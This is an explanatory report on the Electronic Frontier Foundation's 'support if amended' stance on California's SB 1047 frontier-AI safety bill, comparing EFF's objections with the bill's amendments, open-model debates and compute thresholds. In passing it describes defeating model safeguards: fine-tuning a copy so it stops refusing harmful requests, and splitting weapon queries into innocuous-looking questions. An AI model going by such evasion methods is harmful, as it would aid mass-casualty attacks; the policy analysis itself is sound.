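# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections to California's SB 1047

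## What SB 1047 proposed and what position EFF took

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a San Francisco non-profit that defends digital civil liberties, especially privacy and free expression. It litigates, lobbies legislatures, and publishes news and commentary on its blog, Deeplinks. In 2024 it took a position on SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

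EFF registered its position on SB 1047 as "support if amended", a formal label in the California legislature for a group that will back a bill if its author makes certain changes. But the change EFF wanted would have removed nearly everything in the bill except a plan for a public computing cluster.

### The bill

Scott Wiener, the state senator for San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed three sponsors, outside groups that promoted the bill alongside him: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organisation of a research institute concerned with AI risk; Economic Security California Action, which focused mainly on a few large companies' control of computing power; and Encode Justice, a youth movement.

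Wiener told an Assembly committee in June that the bill was meant to support competition and innovation in AI and to reduce the risks of very powerful systems. EFF welcomed the part about competition but objected to most of the part about risk.

The risks in question were extreme ones. The March text spoke of a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use a model to bring about one of four kinds of harm far more easily than they could without it:

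- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage;
- damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal if a human did them;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

Later versions of the bill called these "critical harms" and defined the second and third by mass casualties as well as monetary damage. The duties applied only to developers of "covered models", which were defined mainly by how much computing power was used to train them. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

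Under the March version of the bill, which EFF wrote about, a developer had to decide before training a covered model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This was a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, with a margin for error and for later modification of the model. The developer certified the finding, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the finding had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, the developer had to do more testing, then either make a positive determination or add further safeguards before release.

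Several other duties stayed in the bill, with changes, until the end. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not prevent employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General or punish them for doing so. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model. The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for court orders and civil penalties. In the March and June versions, the penalties ran up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones.

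The bill also proposed CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster where researchers, startups and community groups could do work that otherwise requires a large company's budget. The March text put the state's Department of Technology in charge of the project. The department would hire consultants to plan the cluster and could accept private donations towards it. CalCompute didn't depend on the safety rules, so the legislature could have passed either without the other, and EFF's proposal relied on that.

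### From introduction to veto

The bill changed a good deal on its way through the legislature. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a tracking page, records ten rounds of amendment between March and August 2024, along with these main steps:

| Date (2024) | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–0 |
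| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee approves it, with amendments | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it, with amendments | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, with amendments | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

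By June, the bill's central mechanism, the positive safety determination, had become a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out a catch-22 in it, because a developer had to judge a model before training it, when the model did not yet exist. The Assembly privacy committee's June amendments abolished the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess risks, and from 2028 would need a certificate from an outside auditor. The committee also put the Frontier Model Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the open-source community, industry and academia.

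Wiener made another large set of changes in August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described them, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, as the product of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Consumer Watchdog, which also supported the bill, traced the amendments to suggestions from the AI company Anthropic in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* and complained that they had weakened the bill somewhat. A last round, on 22 August, seems to have changed only the board's make-up, according to Byte Back's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Update* (2024).

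The bill that reached Newsom no longer had a Frontier Model Division. Developers would send their incident reports and statements of compliance to the Attorney General instead, and annual outside audits would start in 2026. The bill kept the protocol, the shutdown capability, and the whistleblower protections, which now also covered contractors.

The final text scaled back CalCompute. It no longer ordered the creation of the cluster, but set up a consortium to draw up a framework for one and report back by January 2026. Even that would take effect only if the legislature funded it.

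### EFF's registered position

EFF (2024) set out its view in a letter dated 26 March to Senator Tom Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. Hayley Tsukayama, EFF's associate director of legislative activism, signed the letter, which has the subject line "Support if amended". EFF spends most of the letter objecting to vague definitions, criminal penalties for developers who wrongly predict the future, the loss of privacy from identifying computing customers, and a focus on distant catastrophes that draws attention away from present harms. Near the end, EFF says it "cannot support the bill as written" and suggests amending it "to focus on the creation of CalCompute".

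"Focus on" is most naturally read as asking for a bill about the CalCompute cluster and not much else. EFF named no safety duty that it wanted to keep, and it said the amendment would let everyone involved concentrate on the cluster. The wording is slightly ambiguous, though, because EFF did not explicitly ask to delete the rest of the bill. Elsewhere in the letter, it called risk assessment by developers good practice that ought to be standard.

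EFF's conditions for CalCompute were that California fund the cluster in full and keep it free of contracts or secretive agreements with the companies it would compete against. The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, similarly told the same committee that private donations to the cluster could allow industry influence, and the committee's analysis suggested that Wiener strengthen the safeguards.

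The heading of EFF's letter describes the bill "as amended 3/26/24", but the legislature made no amendment that day. EFF was almost certainly responding to the 20 March version, since the letter refers to "positive safety determinations" and the next amendment came only on 8 April. The legislature amended the bill nine more times after the 20 March version, so an objection that was fair in March may not hold against the bill Newsom vetoed.

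The committee that received the letter did not record it in its analysis for the 2 April hearing, which lists EFF as neither a supporter nor an opponent. The most likely explanation is that the letter arrived too late, since the analysis says its web citations were last checked on 26 March. By June, the Assembly privacy committee had listed two groups, EFF and Oakland Privacy, under "Support If Amended".

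EFF repeated the position in person at a hearing on 18 June. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, invited anyone else who opposed the bill to speak. After several trade groups did so, Danielle Kando-Kaiser gave EFF's position as "support if amended" and thanked Wiener for the conversation. Bauer-Kahan replied that EFF had thrown her off.

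A group's place in the queue is only limited evidence of its position. A representative of the service workers' union SEIU, which supported the bill, spoke in the same queue because she had been trying to attend two hearings at once. But groups with EFF's label do not have to speak with the opponents. Two weeks later, at a hearing on an unrelated transit bill, a speaker for the Bay Area's BART rail system announced a "support if amended" position when the chair called for supporters.

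### Why EFF is often counted as an opponent

The label describes a group's stance towards a bill's author, not how much of the bill the group wants to change. At the June hearing, the industry association California Life Sciences registered as "oppose unless amended", which sounds much more hostile than EFF's label. It told the committee it wanted an exemption for the life sciences. That exemption would have kept the safety rules for all other fields, while EFF's amendment would have removed them entirely.

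The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, registered outright opposition to SB 1047, but the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that it commended the inclusion of CalCompute. The trade group and EFF largely agreed on which parts of the bill were worth having, although they registered opposite positions and had different reasons.

EFF's recorded position on SB 1047 was "support if amended," so it is wrong to say that EFF registered in opposition. But it is fair to call EFF an opponent of the rules that made the bill famous. Those who wanted the state to oversee frontier AI developers could not have counted on EFF's help in March or June, and Wiener could hardly have accepted the amendment that would have won EFF's support without giving up the purpose of the bill.

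It is uncertain whether EFF changed its registration later in the summer. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a transcript of the 2 July hearing on SB 1047, shows some eleven organisations opposing the bill after the main witnesses, but EFF does not appear to have spoken. No later EFF letter has been found. A new registration would appear in the committee and floor analyses from July and August. The bill's text does show that EFF never got its amendment, since the final version kept the safety rules and included only an unfunded plan for the cluster that EFF wanted California to fund in full.

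### What EFF published

EFF seems to have said very little about SB 1047 to its own readers. Searches found no Deeplinks post devoted to the bill and no copy of the March letter on EFF's website. The letter is on the website of Context Fund, a group from the open-source AI community whose representative, Chris Lengerich, spoke against the bill on 2 July. Although this copy of a letter headed "support" comes from a group that opposed the bill, there is little reason to doubt it, since the heading matches both the Assembly committee's list and Kando-Kaiser's testimony.

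A Deeplinks round-up of the California session, written during the legislature's summer recess, does not mention SB 1047, although the bill was by then among the most fiercely debated in Sacramento. In it, EFF reported that it was tracking nearly 100 California bills, celebrated the defeat of one that would have weakened a data-deletion law, and discussed six others in detail. It opposed five of the six, including bills on age verification, police face recognition and digital replicas of dead performers. The exception was SB 892, which would have set safety, privacy and nondiscrimination standards for AI services bought by the state.

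The omission is weak evidence, because EFF warned readers that the list left out some bills it was working on and even some it cared about. It does suggest that EFF did not campaign on SB 1047 the way it did on data deletion. It also fits the letter's complaint about neglected present-day harms, since the AI bills EFF chose to explain to its members concerned police searches, state purchasing and the use of people's likenesses. The main source for EFF's reasoning on SB 1047 remains the three-page letter about the March draft.

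## EFF's arguments, tested against the bill

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter of 26 March, *S.B. 1047* (2024), contains six objections to the bill and one proposal. Most of these can be checked against two versions of the bill. The 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), shows the words the legislature struck out and added, so it preserves the March language EFF objected to. The enrolled version, also titled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), went to Newsom.

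### Undefined terms

EFF took its first example from the definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident", which the bill required developers to report. In March, the definition included a covered model engaging on its own in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", unless a user had asked for it. EFF pointed out that the bill defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also wondered why unsafe behavior at a user's request did not count.

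EFF was right that the definitions were unclear. A developer could not have known whether two bad outputs in a row counted as a sequence, or how bad they had to be. The question about users is easier to answer, because the same definition separately included unauthorised use of a model's hazardous capability. This would have covered most people who asked a model for help causing a catastrophe.

The legislature largely fixed this problem. In April it added a requirement that the behaviour materially increase the risk of someone using a hazardous capability, and by June it had removed the words "sustained sequence" and "unsafe". Under the June amendments, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an event of any kind would count as an incident only if it "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm. The enrolled bill kept that test.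 People could still argue over what is demonstrable, but a developer would have known what to look for.

EFF's second example was a catch-all in the March text, which listed three kinds of catastrophe and then added other threats "of comparable severity". EFF asked who would decide what was comparable, by what metric and with whose input. The Assembly committee changed "threats" to "grave harms" but otherwise left the catch-all unchanged. It is still in the enrolled bill, with no answer to EFF's questions.

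The objection is valid against the final text, but it is less serious than it looks. The catch-all follows a list of harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and courts generally read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only similar things. A developer would have made the first judgement in its own risk assessment, and a judge would have made the final one if the Attorney General sued.

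Legislative staff partly shared EFF's view. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), called the language on developers' obligations "arguably overly vague" and raised concerns about how often the bill relied on what was reasonable. Wiener promised to keep working on the language. His July letter to a startup incubator and a venture capital firm, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), invited anyone who found the wording unclear to suggest something better. EFF had not offered substitute wording for either phrase.

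### Perjury and wrong predictions

EFF also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose positive safety determinations proved wrong. It called this "a harsh penalty for failing to predict the future correctly" and said it was worse because what developers had to predict was so vague.

EFF was right that the bill created new criminal liability, which came from the penalty of perjury. Developers that made a positive safety determination had to support it with a certificate under that penalty, and other developers had to certify each year, under the same penalty, that they were following the safety rules.

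EFF was wrong about what the crime would be, because perjury requires a knowing lie. Wiener made this point in July to Y Combinator, which had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse: "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." His reply applies equally to EFF's claim. A developer that ran its tests and reported them truthfully would have committed no crime if it turned out to be mistaken, though one that concealed a failed test might have. EFF's point still has some force, since an executive signing a forecast under oath might worry that a prosecutor could later mistake overconfidence for dishonesty.

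The bill did not require developers to declare their models safe, although EFF wrote that it "directs developers to assert" this. Senate Judiciary Committee staff explained that a developer only had to decide whether it could determine that its model was safe. They expected that most developers could not make that determination before training, but those developers could still go ahead under the bill's other safeguards.

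The March bill also treated a developer that made an honest error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other safety duties. EFF replied that problems "may not present themselves that quickly". This was a good criticism because the 30 days began when training ended, not when the developer found the problem. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysis quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, and a fault found in the fourth month of such testing would have missed the deadline.

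Missing it would not necessarily have put the developer in breach, though. The bill withdrew protection from "unreasonable" determinations, meaning those that overlooked a foreseeable risk or a weakness in testing. A risk was foreseeable if a comparable developer or a recognised standards body had identified it by the time of release. A developer who made an honest mistake that nobody else had spotted was probably protected even after 30 days, but this was not explicit in the text.

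EFF's letter does not mention the bill's civil penalties, which would have served its argument better than the criminal ones. The civil penalties could have reached 10 percent of development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million apart from labour, that is $10 million and $30 million. A developer could face these penalties without having lied and, under the March version of the bill, without having caused any harm. The condition of harm or imminent danger in that version applied only to preventive court orders, such as an order to delete the model.

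The legislature dealt with this objection in two steps. In June, the Assembly committee removed the advance determination and the 30-day clause with it. It kept the perjury provision but applied it to certificates of compliance, which mostly concerned what the developer had done rather than what its model might do.

In August, Wiener removed the perjury provision. Calvin wrote that the bill now imposed "no new criminal liability", although existing law on false filings with public agencies still applied. The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The reasoning, that developers cannot foresee every harm, was close to EFF's own.

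Civil penalties on developers for breaking the safety rules now required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The enrolled bill based the 10 and 30 percent figures on the cost of computing power alone. Wiener had told Y Combinator in July that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure. Calvin's description of the August change implies that Wiener's statement was not yet true when Wiener wrote it.

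### Misuse by other people

EFF also argued that developers "cannot control the actions of the people who use their models". The March text did make developers responsible for some of those actions. Before releasing a model without a positive safety determination, a developer had to adopt reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, or from using the model to build another one that caused such harm.

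To show why this is hard, EFF quoted an example from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had found in small tests that language models can use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might tell someone that a project is due and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked website, which the model has no access to. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also stop legitimate uses such as marketing.

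EFF's phishing argument is about what safeguards inside a model can achieve, though EFF presented it as an example of the bill's imprecise language. It would apply even to a perfectly drafted bill. The argument is convincing for phishing but less so for the harms SB 1047 covers.

One reason is that the March definition counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". People can write phishing emails by hand, so a model that only drafted one would rarely meet that test, even if the email enabled an attack on a power grid. A model that sent thousands of tailored emails might make more of a difference, but EFF did not develop that argument.

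With weapons, the model's answer may itself be the dangerous part. If someone asks for instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, a developer can train the model to recognise and refuse the request. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still partly applies here, because an attacker could split the work into questions that each look like routine biology and that a vaccine researcher might also ask. The developer would then have to look at who is asking and at patterns of use. The bill allowed for this because it did not limit safeguards to refusals. It also required developers, as far as reasonably possible, to make harms traceable to the user responsible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do these things much more easily than one that has published the model for anyone to download.

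The bill's limit on which harms counted changed twice. In June the Assembly privacy committee dropped the "significantly more difficult" test because it might excuse a stabbing spree by a robot, on the grounds that the robot's maker could have used a knife just as easily. The replacement excluded only harms that came from publicly accessible information. This broadened the bill on the point that troubled EFF, and the committee admitted that its solution was imperfect.

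The August amendments narrowed the bill again by requiring a model to cause a harm or "materially enable" it. The exclusion for public information now covered only what an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers, which the bill would still cover. The enrolled bill also limited the cyberattack category to models that conducted an attack or gave "precise instructions" for one. A model that wrote a plausible email about a project deadline would have done neither, so the enrolled bill almost certainly did not cover the phishing example.

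### Customer records and shutdown

The know-your-customer rule was the part of the bill closest to EFF's usual work. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment (including card and account numbers), email address and telephone number, along with the IP addresses and times of each access. The operator had to keep "appropriate records of actions taken" for seven years and give them to the Frontier Model Division or the Attorney General on request. It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency.

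EFF objected to the collection of personal information and to the lack of clear rules on how officials could demand the records or a shutdown. It feared "troublesome government control" over models with lawful uses.

The data collection was modest in scale. Senate Judiciary Committee staff stressed that the duties applied only to customers using enough computing power to train the massive models the bill covered, and nearly all of those customers would be companies or large institutions. Wiener said he wanted to stop malicious actors and foreign adversaries from buying that much capacity unnoticed. The bill did not require operators to collect the same details from smaller customers, though a cautious operator might have done so because it could not always tell in advance how much computing power they would use.

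The Assembly privacy committee, like EFF, read the seven-year rule as covering personal data, although "records of actions taken" could mean only records of the operator's own compliance. In its summary, the committee lists the customer information and then says operators must keep "the above records" for seven years.

EFF's complaint about official access was stronger. The records section let officials obtain records on request, with no mention of a warrant, subpoena or notice to the customer. The enrolled bill kept this arrangement but allowed only the Attorney General to make the request. It also added a privacy provision that let operators take steps to avoid collecting personal information they would not otherwise hold, for example by letting a corporate customer give company contact details in place of an individual's. This reduced the information available to the state but added no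 check on the state's access to it.

EFF overstated what the section said about shutdown. The section required operators to be able to shut down computing resources, but it gave no official the power to order a shutdown. Elsewhere, the bill let a court order a full shutdown in a case brought by the Attorney General, and it directed the Frontier Model Division to advise on AI events that might justify a state of emergency and on what the governor could then order. The August amendments removed shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies, according to Calvin, although a court could still grant other relief it thought appropriate.

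### Who could afford to comply

EFF argued that the bill's vagueness would limit competition, because if very few people understood how to comply, only the corporations "with the most money" would be able to operate.

In the April committee analysis, Wiener responded to such concerns by saying that the rules applied to "a very small handful" of developers, whose models cost more than $100 million to train. He said that nearly all startups, and everyone who only built applications on AI models, would have no new duties. If he was right, the companies that had to pay for compliance could afford it.

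In March, though, the $100 million was an estimate and not part of the bill's text. The bill covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and any model expected to perform about as well, however little it cost. A startup that found a cheaper way to match the largest models could have come under the rules. Committee staff asked who would choose the benchmarks for that comparison. The June version made the $100 million a legal condition for newly trained models, and Wiener said he made the change to avoid sweeping in startups. After that, EFF's argument applied mainly to companies trying to join the handful that could train such expensive models, and their legal costs would be small compared with the cost of training.

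The bill also contained a remedy for market concentration that EFF's letter doesn't mention. It required developers of covered models and operators of computing clusters to publish uniform prices and not to discriminate unlawfully between customers. Economic Security California Action wanted these rules. It told the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. Cutting the bill down to CalCompute would have removed the rules. Wiener dropped them anyway in August, and Calvin attributed the decision to feedback from startups as well as larger companies.

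EFF's one suggestion for the rest of the bill was to build in continuing outside input to guard against capture by industry. The legislature did some of this. The enrolled bill barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated, and required the state to consider the views of academics, industry and open-source developers when it updated the computing threshold. But the bill reserved no board seat for a consumer or civil-liberties group.

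### Present harms and distant ones

EFF wrote that a focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away" from the harms AI was already causing. The letter named just one of those harms, an AI market that only large companies could afford to enter.

Wiener conceded in his statement to the Senate committee that the duties would "not address all of AI's risks and harms". At the June hearing, Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill targeted an extremely narrow set of risks, such as the loss of the state's electric grid or another pandemic. He said existing models did not pose these risks but the next generation might, and that lawmakers should not wait for an AI version of Chernobyl.

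When Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting, Wiener pointed to data privacy and social media, where he said legislators had waited until the damage was done. According to CalMatters' transcript, he called the result on privacy a "complete disaster". His reply is awkward for EFF because it has spent years fighting the consequences of weak privacy law.

EFF claimed that SB 1047 drew attention from other problems but gave no example of a bill that suffered, and the legislature was considering dozens of other AI bills at the time. But Irwin told the same hearing that SB 1047 was "all we've been hearing about for the last six months". That is one legislator's impression, but it describes the kind of effect EFF had in mind. Redrafting the safety rules could not have met this objection, because EFF objected to having them as the bill's main subject.

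### A public computing cluster instead

EFF's alternative was CalCompute, a public computing cluster. EFF argued that it could counterbalance private companies and let California set high standards for reducing harm, protecting privacy and promoting innovation. The cluster would also help directly with the market problem by giving people outside the large companies computing power to work with.

Academic researchers did need more computing power. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted Washington Post figures showing that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 of the specialised chips used for AI, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68 in total. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models and academics produced three. Even a fairly small public cluster would have given a group with 68 chips far more computing power. Competing with Meta would have required much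 more money, and neither EFF nor the bill specified how much it would cost to "fully" fund the project.

CalCompute could not have replaced the safety rules, however. The April text made research into the safe deployment of large models part of the cluster's main purpose. That research might have produced better tests and safeguards, but no private developer would have had to use them. A company about to release a dangerous model would have faced the same law as before, and EFF proposed nothing else for that case. Its amendment makes sense if one thinks the catastrophic risks were remote, or that the state was not yet able to write good rules for them, but it is much harder to accept for someone who agreed with Wiener about the danger.

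EFF's other condition was that the cluster be independent of the companies it would compete with, and the final bill partly met it. The enrolled text called for a fully owned and hosted platform, within the University of California if possible. The April version had required the state to hire consultants who could include "private sector stakeholders", but the final version gave the planning to a 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates, technical experts and state staff. The consortium's report had to describe in detail any proposed contracts or partnerships with technology companies, which would have made the "secretive agreements" EFF objected to more difficult. The bill did not forbid deals with those companies, and the university could accept private donations for the cluster if it hosted it.

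## Open models, compute thresholds and speech: EFF beside other critics and supporters

In its March letter, EFF did not mention open-source models, the bill's computing-power threshold, or the First Amendment, although it is known for defending programmers and free expression. Other groups led on these subjects, which took up much of the public argument over SB 1047. EFF came closest to them when it said that developers cannot control what people do with their models "once they are out in the world", and that the state might gain control over models with legitimate uses.

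### Open models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model privately and change it by training it a little further on new data (fine-tuning). The developer can't recall the weights afterwards or see how people use them.

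Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, set out the open-source objection in a letter to Wiener on 8 August. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them, also signed it. They argued that open models help startups and universities use AI and let outsiders test it for risks. They mainly objected that nobody can give "reasonable assurance" about what strangers will do with a general-purpose tool. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that no one will use it to draft a ransom note. EFF made a similar point about phishing emails, but applied it to developers in general.

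The three groups also disliked the bill's definition of an open-source model as one that people may freely modify and redistribute, because many developers publish weights with some restrictions on use. The definition mattered mainly for setting the scope of an advisory committee's work, and the final bill dropped it.

Investors and trade groups put the objection more strongly. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener on 2 August that the bill favoured closed models and gave open ones no specific protection. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024) and other think tanks predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier in a coalition letter. After the August amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce still told legislators in its *Floor Alert* that liability for other people's modifications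 would rule out open release of large models. It compared developers to engine makers held "automatically liable" for any dangerous car someone later built around the engine.

Supporters replied that a mistake in releasing a model openly cannot be undone. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, believes open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm and that terms of service forbidding illegal use do not remove that risk.

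### A released model and a stranger's attack

Suppose a developer spends $120 million on computing power to train a model, using slightly more than 10^26 operations, and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $5,000 on fine-tuning a copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then uses it to attack a power grid and does $600 million of damage. The developer's position would have depended heavily on which version of the bill applied, and two rules changed the most:

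| Version (2024) | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | Fine-tuning after which a copy was no longer the original developer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| March | All copies and modified versions, on anyone's computers | No amount |
| Early June | Those on computers held by the developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licences open to anyone | More than 25% of the original training compute |
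| 18 June | Those the developer controlled | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final | Those the developer controlled | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |

The March version of the bill gave developers one safe route, the positive safety determination, which had to account for dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model. A developer that made the determination carefully could publish the weights, and a stranger's attack would probably not have put it in breach.

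The March bill required a developer that could not make the determination to be able to shut down every copy of the model in any person's possession, as the California Legislature's April markup shows. Nobody can do that once strangers have downloaded the weights, so the critics were right that the March bill ruled out open release for these models. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, defended the bill's constitutionality but accepted that developers of openly released models probably could not take the precautions it required.

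The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the impossible shutdown duty in June. It explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware running a model, and that the models people downloaded would not contain a "kill switch". Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, because the new definition limited derivatives to those under the developer's control but set no such limit on "a covered model" itself. But the same text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy downloaded by a stranger would have fallen outside the rule. The final text settled the matter by also limiting the original model to one "controlled by a developer".

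The firm also warned that hackers could exploit kill switches, much as they could exploit encryption backdoors. EFF has fought such backdoors for decades but did not make this comparison in its letter.

The June amendments also made the developer's position harder by removing the option to certify a model as safe. Every developer of a covered model therefore had to give reasonable assurance about derivatives as well as the original. The committee doubted that this was possible. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data, yet a developer would have stayed responsible for a copy until someone had fine-tuned it with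 nearly a third of the threshold compute.

The final text, the California Legislature's enrolled bill, set a standard of reasonable care. Before publishing the weights, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of its tests and take reasonable care over safeguards, including safeguards for derivatives. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. After the attack, the developer would not have had to shut down the stranger's copy. It probably would not have had to report the incident, since the reporting duty covered only derivatives the developer controlled.

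If the Attorney General sued, the first question would be whether the release had caused or materially enabled the attack. Calvin explained that a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended bill, similarly predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have done the harm anyway. A stranger with $5,000 could not have trained a $120 million model, so this defence would probably fail unless an equally capable model was already public or the attack had not needed one.

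The case would then depend on the developer's care. A court would consider how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A developer that never checked what its model could do after cheap fine-tuning would have a weak defence and could face a penalty of up to $12 million as well as damages, while one that had tested thoroughly for this and found no serious ability to attack infrastructure would have a good defence. The Chamber of Commerce was therefore right that a developer could be liable after someone else's crime, but wrong to suggest that liability would be automatic.

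The developer's lawyers could also have relied on an apparent drafting mistake in the final text. The legislature put the new $10 million figure into the definitions of both a derivative and a new covered model. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which excludes the stranger's copy. A court might well have rejected this reading, since the bill separately required the developer's tests to address modifications made after training, and the original model would still have helped to cause the harm.

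The bill would have placed no duties on the stranger, although ordinary criminal law would apply to the attack. The know-your-customer rule would not have helped either, because $5,000 of fine-tuning used far less computing than the rule's threshold.

The final bill allowed open release but made it riskier for a model that cheap fine-tuning could turn into a weapon. A developer that published the weights could not monitor or block users, so it would have had to keep the dangerous ability out of the model or not publish the weights. The open-source groups fairly complained that the burden was unequal, but the reason for it matters more, because a developer that keeps its weights private has far more power to stop a disaster.

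### Size as a measure of danger

In the bill, an operation is a single step of arithmetic. The bill defined a computing cluster as one that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. The smallest such cluster would need about 11 and a half days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations, and longer in practice. According to Kohler, the bill adapted its compute thresholds from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The European Union set a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

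From June, the bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations had no minimum cost until Wiener added one of $10 million in August. Both dollar figures were to be adjusted annually for inflation, but no agency could otherwise change them.

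Critics disagreed about whether these thresholds would cover more or fewer models over time. The International Center for Law & Economics coalition expected computing to become so cheap that a competitor could train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. The Assembly committee recognised this problem and said the legislature might eventually have to lower the cost threshold.

Andreessen Horowitz expected the rules to eventually apply to startups. It noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer using 3 × 10^25 operations in mid-2024 would pass 10^26 in about ten months. But the bill would still not cover the developer's lower-cost competitors unless they also spent $100 million on computing power for one model. The firm pointed to startups that had raised more than that from investors, but this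 does not show that they would spend it on training a single model.

The firm also misread the fine-tuning rule in its letter. It said three existing models, including GPT-4 and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, already exceeded the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. But it was counting the operations used in their original training, and the limit applied to further training of a model that was already covered. The firm also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Such a person would have made a derivative, but the bill placed its duties on developers, and a small modification did not make someone a developer.

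The best argument for using size is that developers know before they start roughly how much computing power they will use. They can't know exactly what a model will be able to do, so a rule based on ability would leave them unsure whether it applied. Using size also kept nearly all small companies and academics outside the bill's scope.

The main argument against the compute threshold is that a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. The California Chamber of Commerce called the definition "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because it covered large harmless models and missed cheaper, more efficient ones that could be dangerous. The Assembly committee had conceded much of this in June, when it said that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be completely harmless.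 Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed the bill.

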